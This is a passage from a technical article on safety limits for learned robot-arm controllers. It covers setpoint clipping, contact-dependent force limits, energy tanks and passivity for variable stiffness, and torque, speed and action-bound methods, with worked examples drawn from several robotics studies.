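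The smoothing in the second step limits such a spike. If the smoothed target moves by 1 mm per cycle, the error takes ten cycles to cross from one side to the other, and the damping term peaks at 89 N. Many impedance controllers also avoid the spike by computing damping from the gripper's measured velocity, as in the law at the start of this section, so a jump in the target doesn't affect the damping term.

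The third is the robot's own limit on how fast torque may change. A force of 890 N at a point 50 cm from a joint requires 445 Nm, five times what the Franka's strongest joints can exert, so an unfiltered spike would stop the arm with a fault rather than cause a blow. Some software also prevents the fault. CRISP, another open-source set of controllers, has a final stage that clamps both the torque and its rate of change, according to learnsyslab. Its default configurations include a clipped controller, which utiasDSL's *Available controllers* describes as very stiff but safe because of the clipping.

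The formula gives an 890 N transient, but this is not a realistic danger on a Franka arm. Luo and colleagues write that their principle is easy to apply to any torque-controlled robot. Anyone applying it to an arm that doesn't limit torque changes should use the smoothing as well as the clip.

The bound also leaves out two sources of force. The full control law in *SERL* includes a feedforward force, which the controller adds regardless of the error, so the clip doesn't limit it. The clip also doesn't remove the momentum of a moving arm. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m at 11 cm/s. Ignoring the controller's own push, the peak force is the speed times the square root of the product of mass and stiffness, or about 43 N. The force falls to the clipped spring's 10 N only after the impact has died away.

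### Does the clip slow free motion?

Luo and colleagues state that the clip doesn't obstruct movement through free space as long as

$$M\,\Delta \ge |a|_{\max}$$

where $M$ is the number of controller cycles per decision and $|a|_{\max}$ the largest displacement the policy can command. The reasoning is that the setpoint can be $\Delta$ ahead of the gripper in every cycle. If the gripper caught up each time, it would cover $\Delta$ per cycle and $M\Delta$ per decision. With 100 cycles and a clip of 5 mm this comes to 50 cm, far more than a typical action.

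But catching up by 5 mm every millisecond would require a speed of 5 m/s. Meeting the condition is necessary for fast motion but not sufficient, because the clip also caps the force that accelerates the arm. With the illustrative gains and damping based on measured velocity, the spring pulls with at most 10 N and the damper resists with 89 N for each metre per second. The two balance at 11 cm/s, so the gripper covers only about 1.1 cm per decision. If the damping is instead based on the rate of change of the clipped error, it is zero while the clip is active, because the clipped error stays constant. The arm then keeps accelerating, which makes free motion faster and a collision harder.

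A message in *SERL*'s example script says to expect slower motion with the clip on, but a recording in the paper shows a fast movement through free space that the clip does not affect. How much the clip slows the robot depends on the gains as well as on $\Delta$.

### What SERL and its successor show

The direct evidence for setpoint clipping is two controller recordings from a physical Franka arm, which confirm that it works as designed. In one, the policy's target moves into a hard surface and keeps going, while the clipped setpoint stays close to the gripper. The other shows fast free motion.

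Starting from 20 human demonstrations per task, Luo and colleagues trained a policy to insert a circuit-board connector in 20 minutes, one to route a cable through a clip in 31 minutes, and two to move an object between bins, one for each direction, in a total of 105 minutes. All the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. A group at the University of Washington set up the software in under three hours and trained a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, also with 100 successes out of 100.

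HIL-SERL, the successor system, adds a person who can take over the robot during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same clip for contact tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Policies for four steps of assembling a computer motherboard, including inserting a memory card and a solid-state drive, each reached 100% success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The computer booted after the robot carried out the whole assembly, which the team takes as a sign that training hadn't damaged the delicate parts.

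The policy bypassed the clip when flipping an object in a pan or whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. For these tasks, it commanded forces and torques at the gripper directly. These go into the feedforward term, which the clip doesn't limit.

Luo and colleagues call the clip crucial for learning contact-rich tasks, but neither team reports a comparison with the clip switched off, or a count of bent pins and safety stops. Other parts of the systems could also have prevented damage. The demonstrations guided the policies towards sensible motions from the start, and in HIL-SERL a person could intervene before a bad action did harm. The success rates therefore show that a robot can learn precise contact tasks with the clip in place, but how much damage the clip prevents hasn't been measured.

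### Limits that shrink on contact

The clip allows the same force in the air as against a circuit board. A controller that measured contact force could set a different limit for each. Luo and colleagues give two reasons against relying on force sensors. The sensors can be noisy, and suitable hardware and calibration are hard to get right. Even with a reliable threshold, it isn't obvious how the robot should move so that it obeys the force limit and the policy can still learn. They object only to making the protection depend on the sensors, and their policies still receive force and torque readings as observations.

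*SHaRe-RL* is a good test of these objections, because its force limit depends directly on a sensor. Stranghöner and colleagues trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm with a force sensor in its wrist, to insert electrical connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Their controller converts the policy's commands to forces 500 times a second and clips them before they reach the robot's own force controller. The limit on each axis is

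$$F_{\text{lim}} = F_{\max}\left[\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-F/\theta}\right]$$

where $F$ is the measured contact force, $F_{\max}$ the limit in free space, $\alpha_{\min}$ the smallest fraction to which the limit can shrink, and $\theta$ a constant that sets how quickly it shrinks. They chose the constants so that the limit is 30 N in the air and settles at 5 N in contact. For rotation, the corresponding values are 10 and 0.5 Nm.

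The floor $\alpha_{\min}$ stabilizes the contact force. Suppose that the arm always pushes as hard as the limit allows, and that this force appears in the next measurement. Without a floor, $\theta$ has to be 2.8 N for a measured force of 5 N to produce a limit of 5 N. But the arm never settles at that force. It first presses with 30 N, which cuts the limit to almost zero. The force then disappears, so the limit returns to 30 N and the cycle repeats. With a floor of 0.12 and $\theta$ at 1.7 N, the successive forces are 30, 3.6, 6.8, 4.1, 6.0, 4.4 N and so on, converging to 5 N. Stranghöner and colleagues derive the general condition that the steady force is stable if a small change in the measured force causes a smaller change in the limit.

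They tested the mechanism by commanding 20 N against a rigid stop in 20 trials. The force took 0.3 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target, then stayed there with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. This is the best measurement of a contact-force limit in any of these systems, but it covers only the settled force. The limit can't shrink until the sensor detects contact, and 0.3 seconds is long enough to bend a pin. The team's proof that the limit bounds contact force also assumes that measured and commanded force match, which isn't true during an impact.

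Stranghöner and colleagues also compared their limit with a HIL-SERL-style clip while a person steered the robot to record demonstrations. With the shrinking limit, the operator succeeded every time and took 4.5 seconds on average. With the clip, the operator succeeded 90% of the time and took 5.2 seconds on average, and every failure was a timeout. This fits the calculation above, in which a fixed force limit also limits speed, but it isn't evidence about damage.

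In the same paper, after three hours of training, *SHaRe-RL* policies succeeded in 100% of trials and HIL-SERL policies in 65%. But the *SHaRe-RL* policies controlled only three axes during the final insertion, with scripted motions for the rest of the task, while the HIL-SERL policies had to control all six axes from start to finish. The result supports dividing up the task but can't isolate the effect of the force limit.

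The design largely resolves *SERL*'s objection about motion, because a robot that reaches the limit pushes less hard and continues the trial without having to stop or plan a new path. The objection about sensors is harder to dismiss. With the constants from the example, a false reading of 2 N in free space would cut the limit from 30 N to about 12 N and slow the arm. A sensor stuck at zero would be more dangerous, because it would leave the limit at 30 N during contact. *SERL*'s clip avoids this failure because it relies on the joint-angle measurements that the controller needs anyway.

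Cheaper force estimation may weaken the hardware part of the objection. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates external forces from motor current or voltage, without a force sensor, and applies the method to an arm, a robot hand and a humanoid. But a limit like *SHaRe-RL*'s works only if the estimate is accurate at the moment of impact, and Franka Robotics' warning about estimates during high acceleration applies to that moment.

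### Giving the policy the force limit as an input

A policy could also learn to stay below a force limit by moving more carefully. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) trained policies to do this in simulation, where a Franka arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. The policy's inputs include the measured contact force and the maximum allowed force along the hole's axis. It chooses how fast to advance, small corrections to the peg's pose, and the controller's stiffness within a permitted range. The reward penalises forces near or above the limit, which varies between 6.5 and 9 N across training attempts.

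The controller enforces the stiffness range but not the force limit, which the policy only learns to stay below. The policy completed 96.5% of insertions, but only 85.8% of attempts both succeeded and stayed below the limit throughout, so about one in nine completed insertions exceeded it. A controller with fixed stiffness and no learning succeeded within the limit in 50.1% of attempts.

To test whether the extra input mattered, He and Deng trained the same kind of policy without it. On average, this policy did almost as well, at 82.4%, and the difference could be due to chance. The input clearly helped when the force limit was tight. At 6.5 N, with friction held constant, policies that received the limit succeeded without exceeding it in 36.9% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for policies without the input. Policies with the input advanced faster when the limit was higher, while the others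 moved the same way regardless of the limit.

The policies no longer limited force reliably when the simulated physics changed substantially. When He and Deng made the contact 25% stiffer, the share of successful attempts within the limit fell to 32.5%. With more friction than in training it fell to 14.9%, and with every change applied at once it fell to zero. Sensor noise had less effect, and policies still reached 94% with moderate noise in their observations. But the underlying force signal came from the simulator, which can separate the contact between peg and hole from the forces of the grip. A wrist sensor on a physical arm measures the combined effect of contact, gravity and acceleration, so this test doesn't settle *SERL*'s objection. A physical robot using such a policy would still need a clip or another limit in its controller for attempts in which the policy presses too hard.

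## Can a policy safely change its own stiffness?

Some tasks require a robot to be stiff at one moment and soft at the next. Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, give the example of a robot inserting a needle, which has to be stiff to pierce the skin and softer once the needle is inside. An engineer who knows when each phase begins can program the changes in advance, but patients, doors, tables and connectors vary. A policy that outputs the stiffness along with the setpoint can adapt to what the robot senses, and this action space did best in Martín-Martín and colleagues' simulated wiping task.

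An arm can be stable at every fixed stiffness and still become unstable when the stiffness changes. Engineers prevent this by capping how fast the stiffness may rise, or by tracking the energy each rise adds. Both methods are mathematically sound, but neither limits contact force, and there have been few tests with learned policies on physical arms.

### How a rise in stiffness adds energy

Take one direction of motion and a setpoint that stays still. Let $x$ be the gripper's displacement from the setpoint, $v$ its velocity, $m$ its effective mass and $F$ any outside force, such as a push from a person. With stiffness $k$ and damping $d$, the gripper obeys

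$$m\,\dot v = -k\,x - d\,v + F.$$

The energy in the system is the gripper's kinetic energy plus the energy in the virtual spring:

$$V = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2.$$

Differentiating this, with $k$ free to change, gives $\dot V = m v \dot v + k x v + \tfrac12 x^2 \dot k$. Substituting the equation of motion cancels the two spring terms and leaves

$$\dot V = F v - d\,v^2 + \tfrac12 x^2\,\frac{dk}{dt}.$$

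The first term is the power the outside world supplies, and the second is the power lost to damping. At a fixed stiffness the third term is zero, so an arm that nobody pushes can only lose energy. When the stiffness rises, the third term is positive unless the gripper is at its setpoint.

Suppose the policy raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the gripper is 3 cm from the setpoint. Even if the gripper is standing still, the spring gains ½ × 700 × 0.03² = 0.315 J, enough to accelerate a 3 kg mass from rest to about 0.46 m/s. The spring's pull rises from 9 N to 30 N, and the motors deliver the extra energy as soon as the gripper moves.

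Lowering the stiffness takes energy out again, but only if the spring is stretched at the time. If a policy stiffens the spring at the far end of each swing and softens it as the gripper passes the setpoint, it adds energy every time and never removes any. With the same two stiffness values and no damping, each half swing carries the gripper 1.8 times as far as the one before, so a 3 cm displacement grows to 18 cm after three half swings. Critical damping is the least damping that prevents overshoot, and about 19% of it is needed to stop the growth in this particular pattern. A policy whose stiffness depends on the gripper's position could produce such a pattern by accident. *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control* (Kronander and Billard, 2016) shows in simulations that changing impedance can make an arm unstable even when it touches nothing and only has to hold a position.

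### Passivity

A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored and received. For the gripper, this means that over any period

$$V(t) - V(0) \le \int_0^t F\,v\,ds.$$

An arm with fixed stiffness and a fixed setpoint satisfies this inequality because damping only removes energy. If the stiffness varies, the third term can make the inequality false.

Control engineers care about passivity because they rarely have a good model of what the robot will touch. Two passive systems in contact remain passive together, so a passive arm stays stable against any table, wall or door that has no energy source of its own. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, also cite a proof that for any arm that isn't passive, some passive object will make it unstable on contact. People can supply energy with their muscles, so the guarantee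 extends to them only as far as the arm's damping can absorb that energy.

### Capping how fast the stiffness rises

Kronander and Billard's stability condition depends only on the stiffness, the damping and their rates of change. The controller doesn't need to know where the gripper is. In one direction, the condition requires a single positive constant $\alpha$ such that, at all times,

$$d \ge \alpha m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot k + \alpha\,\dot d \le 2\alpha k.$$

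The proof replaces the physical energy with a similar function that mixes position and velocity:

$$W = \tfrac12 m (v+\alpha x)^2 + \tfrac12\,(k + \alpha d - \alpha^2 m)\,x^2.$$

In free space its rate of change works out as

$$\dot W = -(d-\alpha m)\,v^2 + \tfrac12\,(\dot k + \alpha \dot d - 2\alpha k)\,x^2.$$

The two inequalities ensure that neither term is positive, so $W$ never grows and the swings stay bounded, even though the physical energy $V$ may rise for a while.

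At constant damping, the second inequality limits stiffness growth to a factor of $e^{2\alpha t}$ in $t$ seconds, where $\alpha$ can be as large as $d/m$. This is a mild rate limit for a well-damped arm. For a 3 kg gripper with damping of 60 N·s/m, a rise from 300 to 1,000 N/m must take at least 30 milliseconds, well under the 100 milliseconds between decisions for a policy that makes 10 a second. With a tenth of the damping, the same rise must take at least 0.3 seconds, or three decisions.

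Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, built the condition into exploration. Their software draws random values for the slack in the two inequalities and computes the damping and stiffness from those, so every schedule it tries satisfies the condition. They trained a policy in simulation to hand an object to a seated person while steering around an obstacle, using 50 updates of 12 attempts each, and then ran it on a physical Franka arm. For comparison, they switched the restriction off for the part of the motion beyond the obstacle. The policy's score kept improving, but the motion began to oscillate and the gains grew without bound.

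Under the guarantee, their chosen $\alpha$ of 0.05 lets the stiffness rise by only about 10% a second at constant damping. Going from 300 to 1,000 N/m would take 12 seconds, longer than the whole handover. Their proof that the arm stays near its path despite modelling errors is stricter, since it assumes margins so wide that, at constant damping, the stiffness can only fall.

They also point out a more basic limitation, which is that the condition applies to free space and doesn't account for contact. Contact is the main reason for varying the stiffness. If the outside force goes back into the calculation, the power entering $W$ is $F(v+\alpha x)$ rather than the true mechanical power $Fv$, so the proof no longer shows that the arm is passive towards the thing it touches.

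*Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee* (2023) uses a different function to derive other conditions, for stiffness that a robot learns from human examples. In *Automated Off-line Generation of Stable Variable Impedance Controllers According to Performance Specifications*, San-Miguel, Alenyà and Puig (2022) check a whole operating range in advance and don't limit how fast the stiffness can change. Their method requires the stiffness to depend on a signal from outside the robot, such as the force a person exerts, so it doesn't cover a policy that reacts to the arm's own position.

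### The energy tank

An energy tank is a number in the controller's software that records how much energy the controller may still add. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013), in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*, applied the idea to variable stiffness and tested it on a seven-joint arm that imitated a surgeon's puncture. For the gripper in the example it works like this:

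1. The tank starts with a budget, say 0.5 J.
2. As the gripper moves, damping removes energy from it, and the controller credits some or all of this loss to the tank. With damping of 60 N·s/m and a speed of 0.1 m/s, up to 0.6 J flows in each second.
3. When the policy raises the stiffness, the controller deducts the energy that this adds to the spring. The rise from 300 to 1,000 N/m at 3 cm costs 0.315 J and leaves 0.185 J.
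4. When the tank falls to a small minimum level, the controller refuses further withdrawals. If the same rise came again before any refill, it would have to stop at about 710 N/m. The policy can still lower the stiffness.
5. When the tank is full, the controller discards any further credit.

Any energy that a change in stiffness adds to the spring comes from the tank, so the total energy of the arm and tank can grow only if something outside pushes the arm. The combined system is therefore passive whatever the policy does. Ferraguti and colleagues explain that the tank needs an upper limit because, without one, a long stretch of harmless motion would store a very large amount of energy, which the controller could use for behaviour that is formally passive but unstable in practice.

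The same energy accounting works for any command. The controller deducts the mechanical power that the command puts into the arm (force times velocity) from the tank, and switches the command off when the tank is empty.

A cap on energy doesn't limit how quickly the energy is released. A tank holding 6 J could accelerate a 3 kg mass from rest to 2 m/s if it emptied at once. Califano and colleagues warn about such bursts and describe a common remedy, a limit on power. With a limit of 0.5 W, the same 6 J takes at least 12 seconds to leave the tank. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues, 2022) uses "power valves" of this kind, which reduce the actions that drain the tank and shut them off when its energy reaches the minimum.

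Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, keep no energy reserve, so energy saved earlier can't be released in a burst. Their controller lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the damping is currently removing energy. At 3 cm of displacement and 0.1 m/s, the 0.6 W of damping in the example allows a rise of about 1,300 N/m per second, so the step from 300 to 1,000 N/m takes half a second. However, a gripper standing still away from its setpoint, such as one pressing on a table, can't stiffen at all. Their second version accepts the new stiffness and reduces the effective stretch of the spring to compensate. They tested both versions on physical robots guided by a person, without a learned policy.

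### Training with a tank

In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) ran the tank while the policy learned. Their tank covers all the energy that the motors put into the robot. If the torque stays constant during a control step, that energy is exactly the torque times the change in joint angle, so the software can compute it from measurements without a model of the robot. They didn't refill the tank, so its balance could only fall.

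Standard learning algorithms assume that the current observation contains everything that affects what happens next. A tank can break this assumption because its level depends on the whole history of the attempt and determines when the controller will cut off the torque. If the policy can't observe the level, the same action in the same position sometimes works and sometimes does nothing. Zanella and colleagues suggest either adding the level to the observations or ending the attempt when the tank is empty, and they chose the second option. On a physical robot, the joints would then brake. Rewards must not be negative in this scheme, or the policy could improve its score by draining the tank early to avoid further penalties.

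Researchers tested the energy tank on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance, with five training runs each with and without the tank. They set the energy budget to the most that a policy trained without a tank had used in 100 attempts. Both versions reached about the same final score, but the one without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The version with the tank learned more slowly, because ending attempts early disrupted exploration, but its final policy used less energy.

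In a second test, they added a tank to an existing policy that opens a simulated door. When an outside force disturbed the arm, the policy's energy use kept growing without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. Both experiments ran only in simulation, and the pendulum has a single joint and touches nothing. The results show that a tank can limit energy use during early exploration, but neither experiment tests the case where a tank is most needed, a physical arm learning in contact with its surroundings.

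### The maze experiment

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a policy that sets its own stiffness. An arm has to find its way out of a maze by touching the walls, without a camera. At each decision, the policy moves the setpoint by up to 3 cm along each of two axes and chooses two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m, one along the direction of motion and one across it. An attempt fails if the contact force exceeds 40 N.

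They varied two things. During training, some policies also had to respect energy limits, and an attempt ended if they broke one. During deployment, a filter between the policy and the controller could enforce such limits. This gives four combinations:

| | No filter in deployment | Filter in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without energy limits | Passivity-agnostic | Passivity-filtered |
| Trained with energy limits | Passivity-aware | Passivity-ensured |

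If the energy tank is about to run out, the filter keeps the stiffness from changing. If energy is leaving the tank too fast, the filter scales down the controller's torque. This reduces both the spring torque and the damping torque that slows the robot.

The first results come from simulation without the filter. Zhang and colleagues took well-performing policies from three training runs and made 100 attempts for each run, under the same limits as in training.

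| Energy limits | Success | Broken limits in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None (energy not counted) |
| 8 J budget | 99.3% | Force, 2 times |
| 4 J budget | 91.3% | Budget, 26 times |
| 8 J budget and 0.7 W power limit | 62% | Budget, 7 times |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because a policy with tighter limits has more ways to fail. For the two policies with only a budget, every failure came from a broken limit. With the power limit, about 114 attempts failed but only seven broke a limit, so most of the failures must have had another cause, such as not finding the exit. The success rate for that setting also had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the three training runs.

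Next, Zhang and colleagues held all the policies to the same 6 J energy budget and 0.5 W power limit. Without the filter, the policy trained without energy limits did worst and consistently broke the power limit. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit, and success rates rose. The only violations were two cases of excessive force by the policy trained with an 8 J budget. The policy trained without energy limits also succeeded with the filter, but it used up its budget faster. The 8 J policy spent less energy and was slightly quicker on average.

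The contrast is smaller than it looks. The policy that kept breaking the power limit had solved the maze every time without any force violations. The 0.5 W power limit is also very tight. If the spring pulls with 30 N, any speed above 1.7 cm/s exceeds it. The violations therefore show that the policy moved faster than an energy rule allowed, not that it oscillated or caused damage.

The physical test had only three trials per policy on a Franka arm. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials, while the policy trained without them failed one of its three when it pressed too hard at a turn. Even if all four policies were equally reliable, a single failure would fall on that policy a quarter of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the filter's role in this failure. According to the discussion of energy use, the filter kept this policy passive, but a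 caption describes the failure as non-passive behaviour. If the filter was on, the trial shows that an arm can stay within its energy limits and still push too hard.

### What the filter counts as energy use

In the derivation above, energy enters the spring when the stiffness rises, even if the gripper is still. Zhang and colleagues' tank instead tracks the power that the spring delivers to the arm, which is force times velocity, so raising the stiffness while the arm is at rest takes no energy from the tank.

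Raising the stiffness draws down the tank later, when the gripper moves. Suppose the stiffness rises from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the gripper is 3 cm from the setpoint, and the gripper then moves to the setpoint. The spring delivers 0.45 J on the way, of which it already held 0.135 J and the rise added 0.315 J. The filter deducts all 0.45 J from the tank, and it adds energy back when the arm pushes back into the spring. Damping aside, the sum of the tank level and the arm's kinetic energy therefore stays constant, so the budget caps the kinetic energy.

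Zhang and colleagues' filter has the advantage of counting the energy a policy adds by moving the setpoint, which can happen without any change in stiffness. At 1,000 N/m, a setpoint that jumps 3 cm away from the gripper puts 0.45 J into the spring. The derivation omits this energy because it assumes a fixed setpoint, and so does an energy tank that tracks only changes in stiffness.

The filter reacts late, however. In an undamped arm without a power limit, the pumping pattern described earlier could run for three half swings, which deliver 0.45, 1.5 and 5 J, before a fourth exceeded a 6 J budget. If the tank runs out mid-movement, the filter holds the stiffness at its current high value, so the energy still in the spring reaches the arm anyway. The damping and power limit in the actual experiment reduce both problems.

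### Force, budgets and hidden violations

Passivity places no limit on force. If the policy leaves the setpoint deep inside a wall, the spring keeps pressing hard, but nothing moves, so no power flows and the tank stays full. Califano and colleagues reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety, and question using a tank to make a controller passive if its designer has already made it safe. They recommend using the tank to monitor energy and power rather than as a guarantee. Engineers pair it with a force limit, such as Zhang and colleagues' 40 N threshold, or with a clipped setpoint.

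The designer also has to choose the energy budget. Zhang and colleagues chose a range of 4 to 10 J after preliminary trials, because smaller budgets made the task infeasible and larger ones had little effect. San-Miguel and colleagues also note that energy tanks need fine-tuning on a real robot. A 6 J budget is enough for 19 of the stiffness jumps in the example, so it won't prevent the first few.

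Zanella and colleagues have a partial answer. They run a trained policy many times, record the most energy it needs, and set the budget slightly above that. An empty tank then indicates something unusual, such as a collision or a jammed door. But the method needs a policy that can already do the task, so it can't supply a budget for the first hours of learning on a physical arm unless a simulator gives a good estimate.

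The third objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a filter that is active during training hides violations from the learning algorithm. The filter corrects an unsafe action before it has any effect, so the policy receives no penalty and does not learn to avoid the action. With the filter on, the same action also has different effects depending on how full the tank is. They therefore left the filter off during training and ended any attempt that broke a limit. This is acceptable in simulation, but on a physical robot it would remove the protection when the policy is most erratic.

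Training with a tank doesn't have to hide anything, though. In Zanella and colleagues' version, an empty tank ends the attempt, so the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. Their other option is to add the tank level to the observations, which would make the filter's behaviour predictable. Zhang and colleagues left the level out to keep the observations compact, so their policies had to learn to save energy without knowing how much was left. They also never trained a policy with the filter on, so the masking effect is plausible, but neither study measured it.

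### Bounds on the gains themselves

A designer can also restrict the stiffness and damping values that the policy may choose. *ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) does this for simulated human bodies that imitate recorded movements and reproduce the measured forces between foot and ground. For each joint, the policy outputs a setpoint, a stiffness and a damping. The stiffness can range from about 0.29 to 3.5 times its nominal value, and the damping from 0.22 to 4.5 times. These nominal values scale with the joint's inertia. A filter with a time constant of 50 milliseconds slows every change.

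The upper limits that matter come from the time step. For a free joint with inertia $I$ and a controller that updates every $h$ seconds, Jammot and Özdil derive

$$k_d < \frac{2I}{h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_p < \frac{4I}{h^2} - \frac{2k_d}{h}.$$

The first limit is on the damping gain $k_d$. During one step, damping changes the joint's velocity by $k_d h/I$ times its current value. If that factor exceeds 2, the joint ends the step moving backwards faster than it was moving forwards, and its speed grows with each further step. With an inertia $I$ of 0.02 kg·m² and a step $h$ of 2 milliseconds, $k_d$ must stay below 20 Nm per rad/s.

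The inertia that a joint has to move changes with contact. An ankle works against the whole body when the foot is on the ground but moves only the foot when it is in the air, so damping that is stable in one phase can be unstable in the next. The nominal ankle damping exceeded the stability limit in every frame of the swing phase. The learned damping dropped before the foot left the ground and stayed below the limit in 99.99% of swing frames, so in this case variable gains made the joint more stable than fixed ones. When Jammot and Özdil confined the damping to within 10% of nominal, the jerkiness of the torque rose sixfold, which shows that a narrow range is safe only if it is centered on a safe value. Jerkiness also tripled when the gains changed too slowly, with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, because they lagged behind the contacts.

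This design doesn't enforce stability. The policy learned to avoid damping values beyond the limit, but the permitted range still includes them. The 50-millisecond filter doesn't ensure that Kronander and Billard's condition is met either. If the policy switches from the lowest to the highest stiffness, the filtered value rises by 57% in the first 10 milliseconds, slightly more than the 49% that the condition allows for the 3 kg gripper at a damping of 60 N·s/m.

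The time-step formulas describe a simulated joint, and the stiffness limits of real devices are much lower. At 1,000 cycles a second and with little damping, the second formula would permit about a hundred times the stiffness that Aiple and Schiele measured on their force-feedback glove. These devices have delays and flexible parts that the formula leaves out.

Colgate's passivity condition, a standard rule for physical devices, accounts for the energy that a sampled spring adds. If the controller adds no damping of its own, the device's physical damping must exceed half the stiffness times the cycle time. For a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, this threshold is 0.5 N·s/m at 1,000 cycles a second and 50 N·s/m at 10 cycles a second. Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger showed that the rule is stricter than stability requires if the loop has no delay. With a delay, some settings that satisfy the rule are unstable,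 so an engineer setting the policy's maximum stiffness has to include the delay in the calculation or measure the limit on the device.

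## What do speed, torque and workspace limits guarantee?

Speed, torque and workspace limits each bound only one quantity. A speed limit bounds the energy of a collision, but a slow robot can still push hard. Bounding that force takes a torque limit, which doesn't by itself bound the collision energy. A workspace limit usually applies only to the gripper, which can still cross the boundary if it approaches too fast to stop. Researchers have therefore developed methods that check before each action whether the robot can still brake. In simulation, some of these methods have cut violations to zero. On physical robots, they depend on a good model of the arm and on knowing where the obstacles are.

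### Clipping, scaling and remapping

When an action exceeds its limits, the software has to send a different one. Suppose a policy moves a gripper along two axes, and each component of the action must lie between -1 and 1. If the policy outputs (2, 0.5), the action points 14 degrees away from the first axis. Clipping each component gives (1, 0.5), which points 27 degrees away, so the gripper may hit an obstacle it would have passed. Scaling the whole vector until it fits gives (1, 0.25), which is shorter than the original action but points in the same direction.

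Scaling has a drawback too, because one extreme component shrinks all the others. For example, it turns (20, 0.5) into (1, 0.025). If the second component lifts the gripper clear of a table, scaling removes almost all of the lift, whereas clipping would leave it unchanged.

A policy that rarely reaches its limits can start to exceed them when someone speeds it up. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) sped up policies learned from human demonstrations. Their simulated controller clips each component of the gripper command separately, at 5 cm for translation and 0.5 radians for rotation. At the original speed, clipping affected almost no actions. When they requested twice the speed, 59.7% of actions exceeded the bound in at least one component. This figure doesn't measure how much clipping would have changed the direction of motion.

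They avoided the distortion by widening the permitted range fourfold, and the largest component they then observed was 1.52 times the old bound. A wider range is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot it allows larger mistakes. They kept limits of 35 mm and 0.06 radians per step on their physical arm, and no command exceeded those limits at the speeds they tested. At 30 steps a second, 35 mm per step still allows about 1 m/s.

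Clipping and scaling usually apply the same bounds whether a joint is in the middle of its travel or one degree from its end stop. A third method first works out which commands are feasible in the robot's present state, then spreads the policy's whole output range over them. For a joint's acceleration $a$ and an action $m$ between -1 and 1, the mapping is

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

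If the joint can safely accelerate at anything from -10 to 4 rad/s², an action of 1 produces 4 rad/s², an action of -1 produces -10, and an action of 0 produces -3. Every output is valid, so nothing needs correcting afterwards. Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2024), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator*, call this action masking and prefer it to replacing or projecting unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them. Clipping also affects the gradients the policy learns from. The disadvantage of action masking is that the same action has different effects in different states. Here an action of 0 brakes the joint, but in the middle of its travel the same action might do nothing. The policy therefore has to observe the joint's position and motion to predict what its actions will do.

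### Impact energy and pushing force

The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac12 m v^2$, so cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the energy to a sixteenth. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg has 1.5 J of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 0.09 J at 0.25 m/s. If it hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the peak force falls from 387 N to 97 N, assuming the motors add no force.

A speed cap doesn't limit the force of a slow push. An arm can pin someone's hand against a table without exceeding the cap, because it isn't moving. If one joint exerts a torque of 87 Nm and the hand is 80 cm from that joint, the arm presses on the hand with about 109 N.

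A torque cap of 20 Nm reduces this force to 25 N, but the arm can still build up speed. Over one radian, 20 Nm adds 20 J, enough to bring the 3 kg mass to 3.7 m/s without friction or a speed limit. An arm that works near people therefore needs both a torque cap and a speed cap.

A low torque cap can also make the robot more dangerous, because motors use torque to brake and to hold things up. Holding a 3 kg load at the end of a horizontal 80 cm arm takes 23.5 Nm, even if the arm weighs nothing. With a total cap of 20 Nm, the load sinks. If the load is already swinging down at 2 rad/s, the motor can't stop it at that height, but with 87 Nm it could do so within about 5 cm. If the designer exempts the torque that counteracts gravity from the cap, the arm can hold the load, but with 20 Nm left for braking, it needs about 15 cm to stop the same swing.

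Capping torque doesn't keep joints within their range either. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) had a simulated Unitree H1, a 19-joint humanoid robot, walk under aggressive speed commands. With the policy alone, 84% of trials ended in a joint-limit violation and 16% in a collision between parts of the robot's body. Clipping the torques to what the motors can deliver didn't change these results.

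### A position limit needs a speed limit

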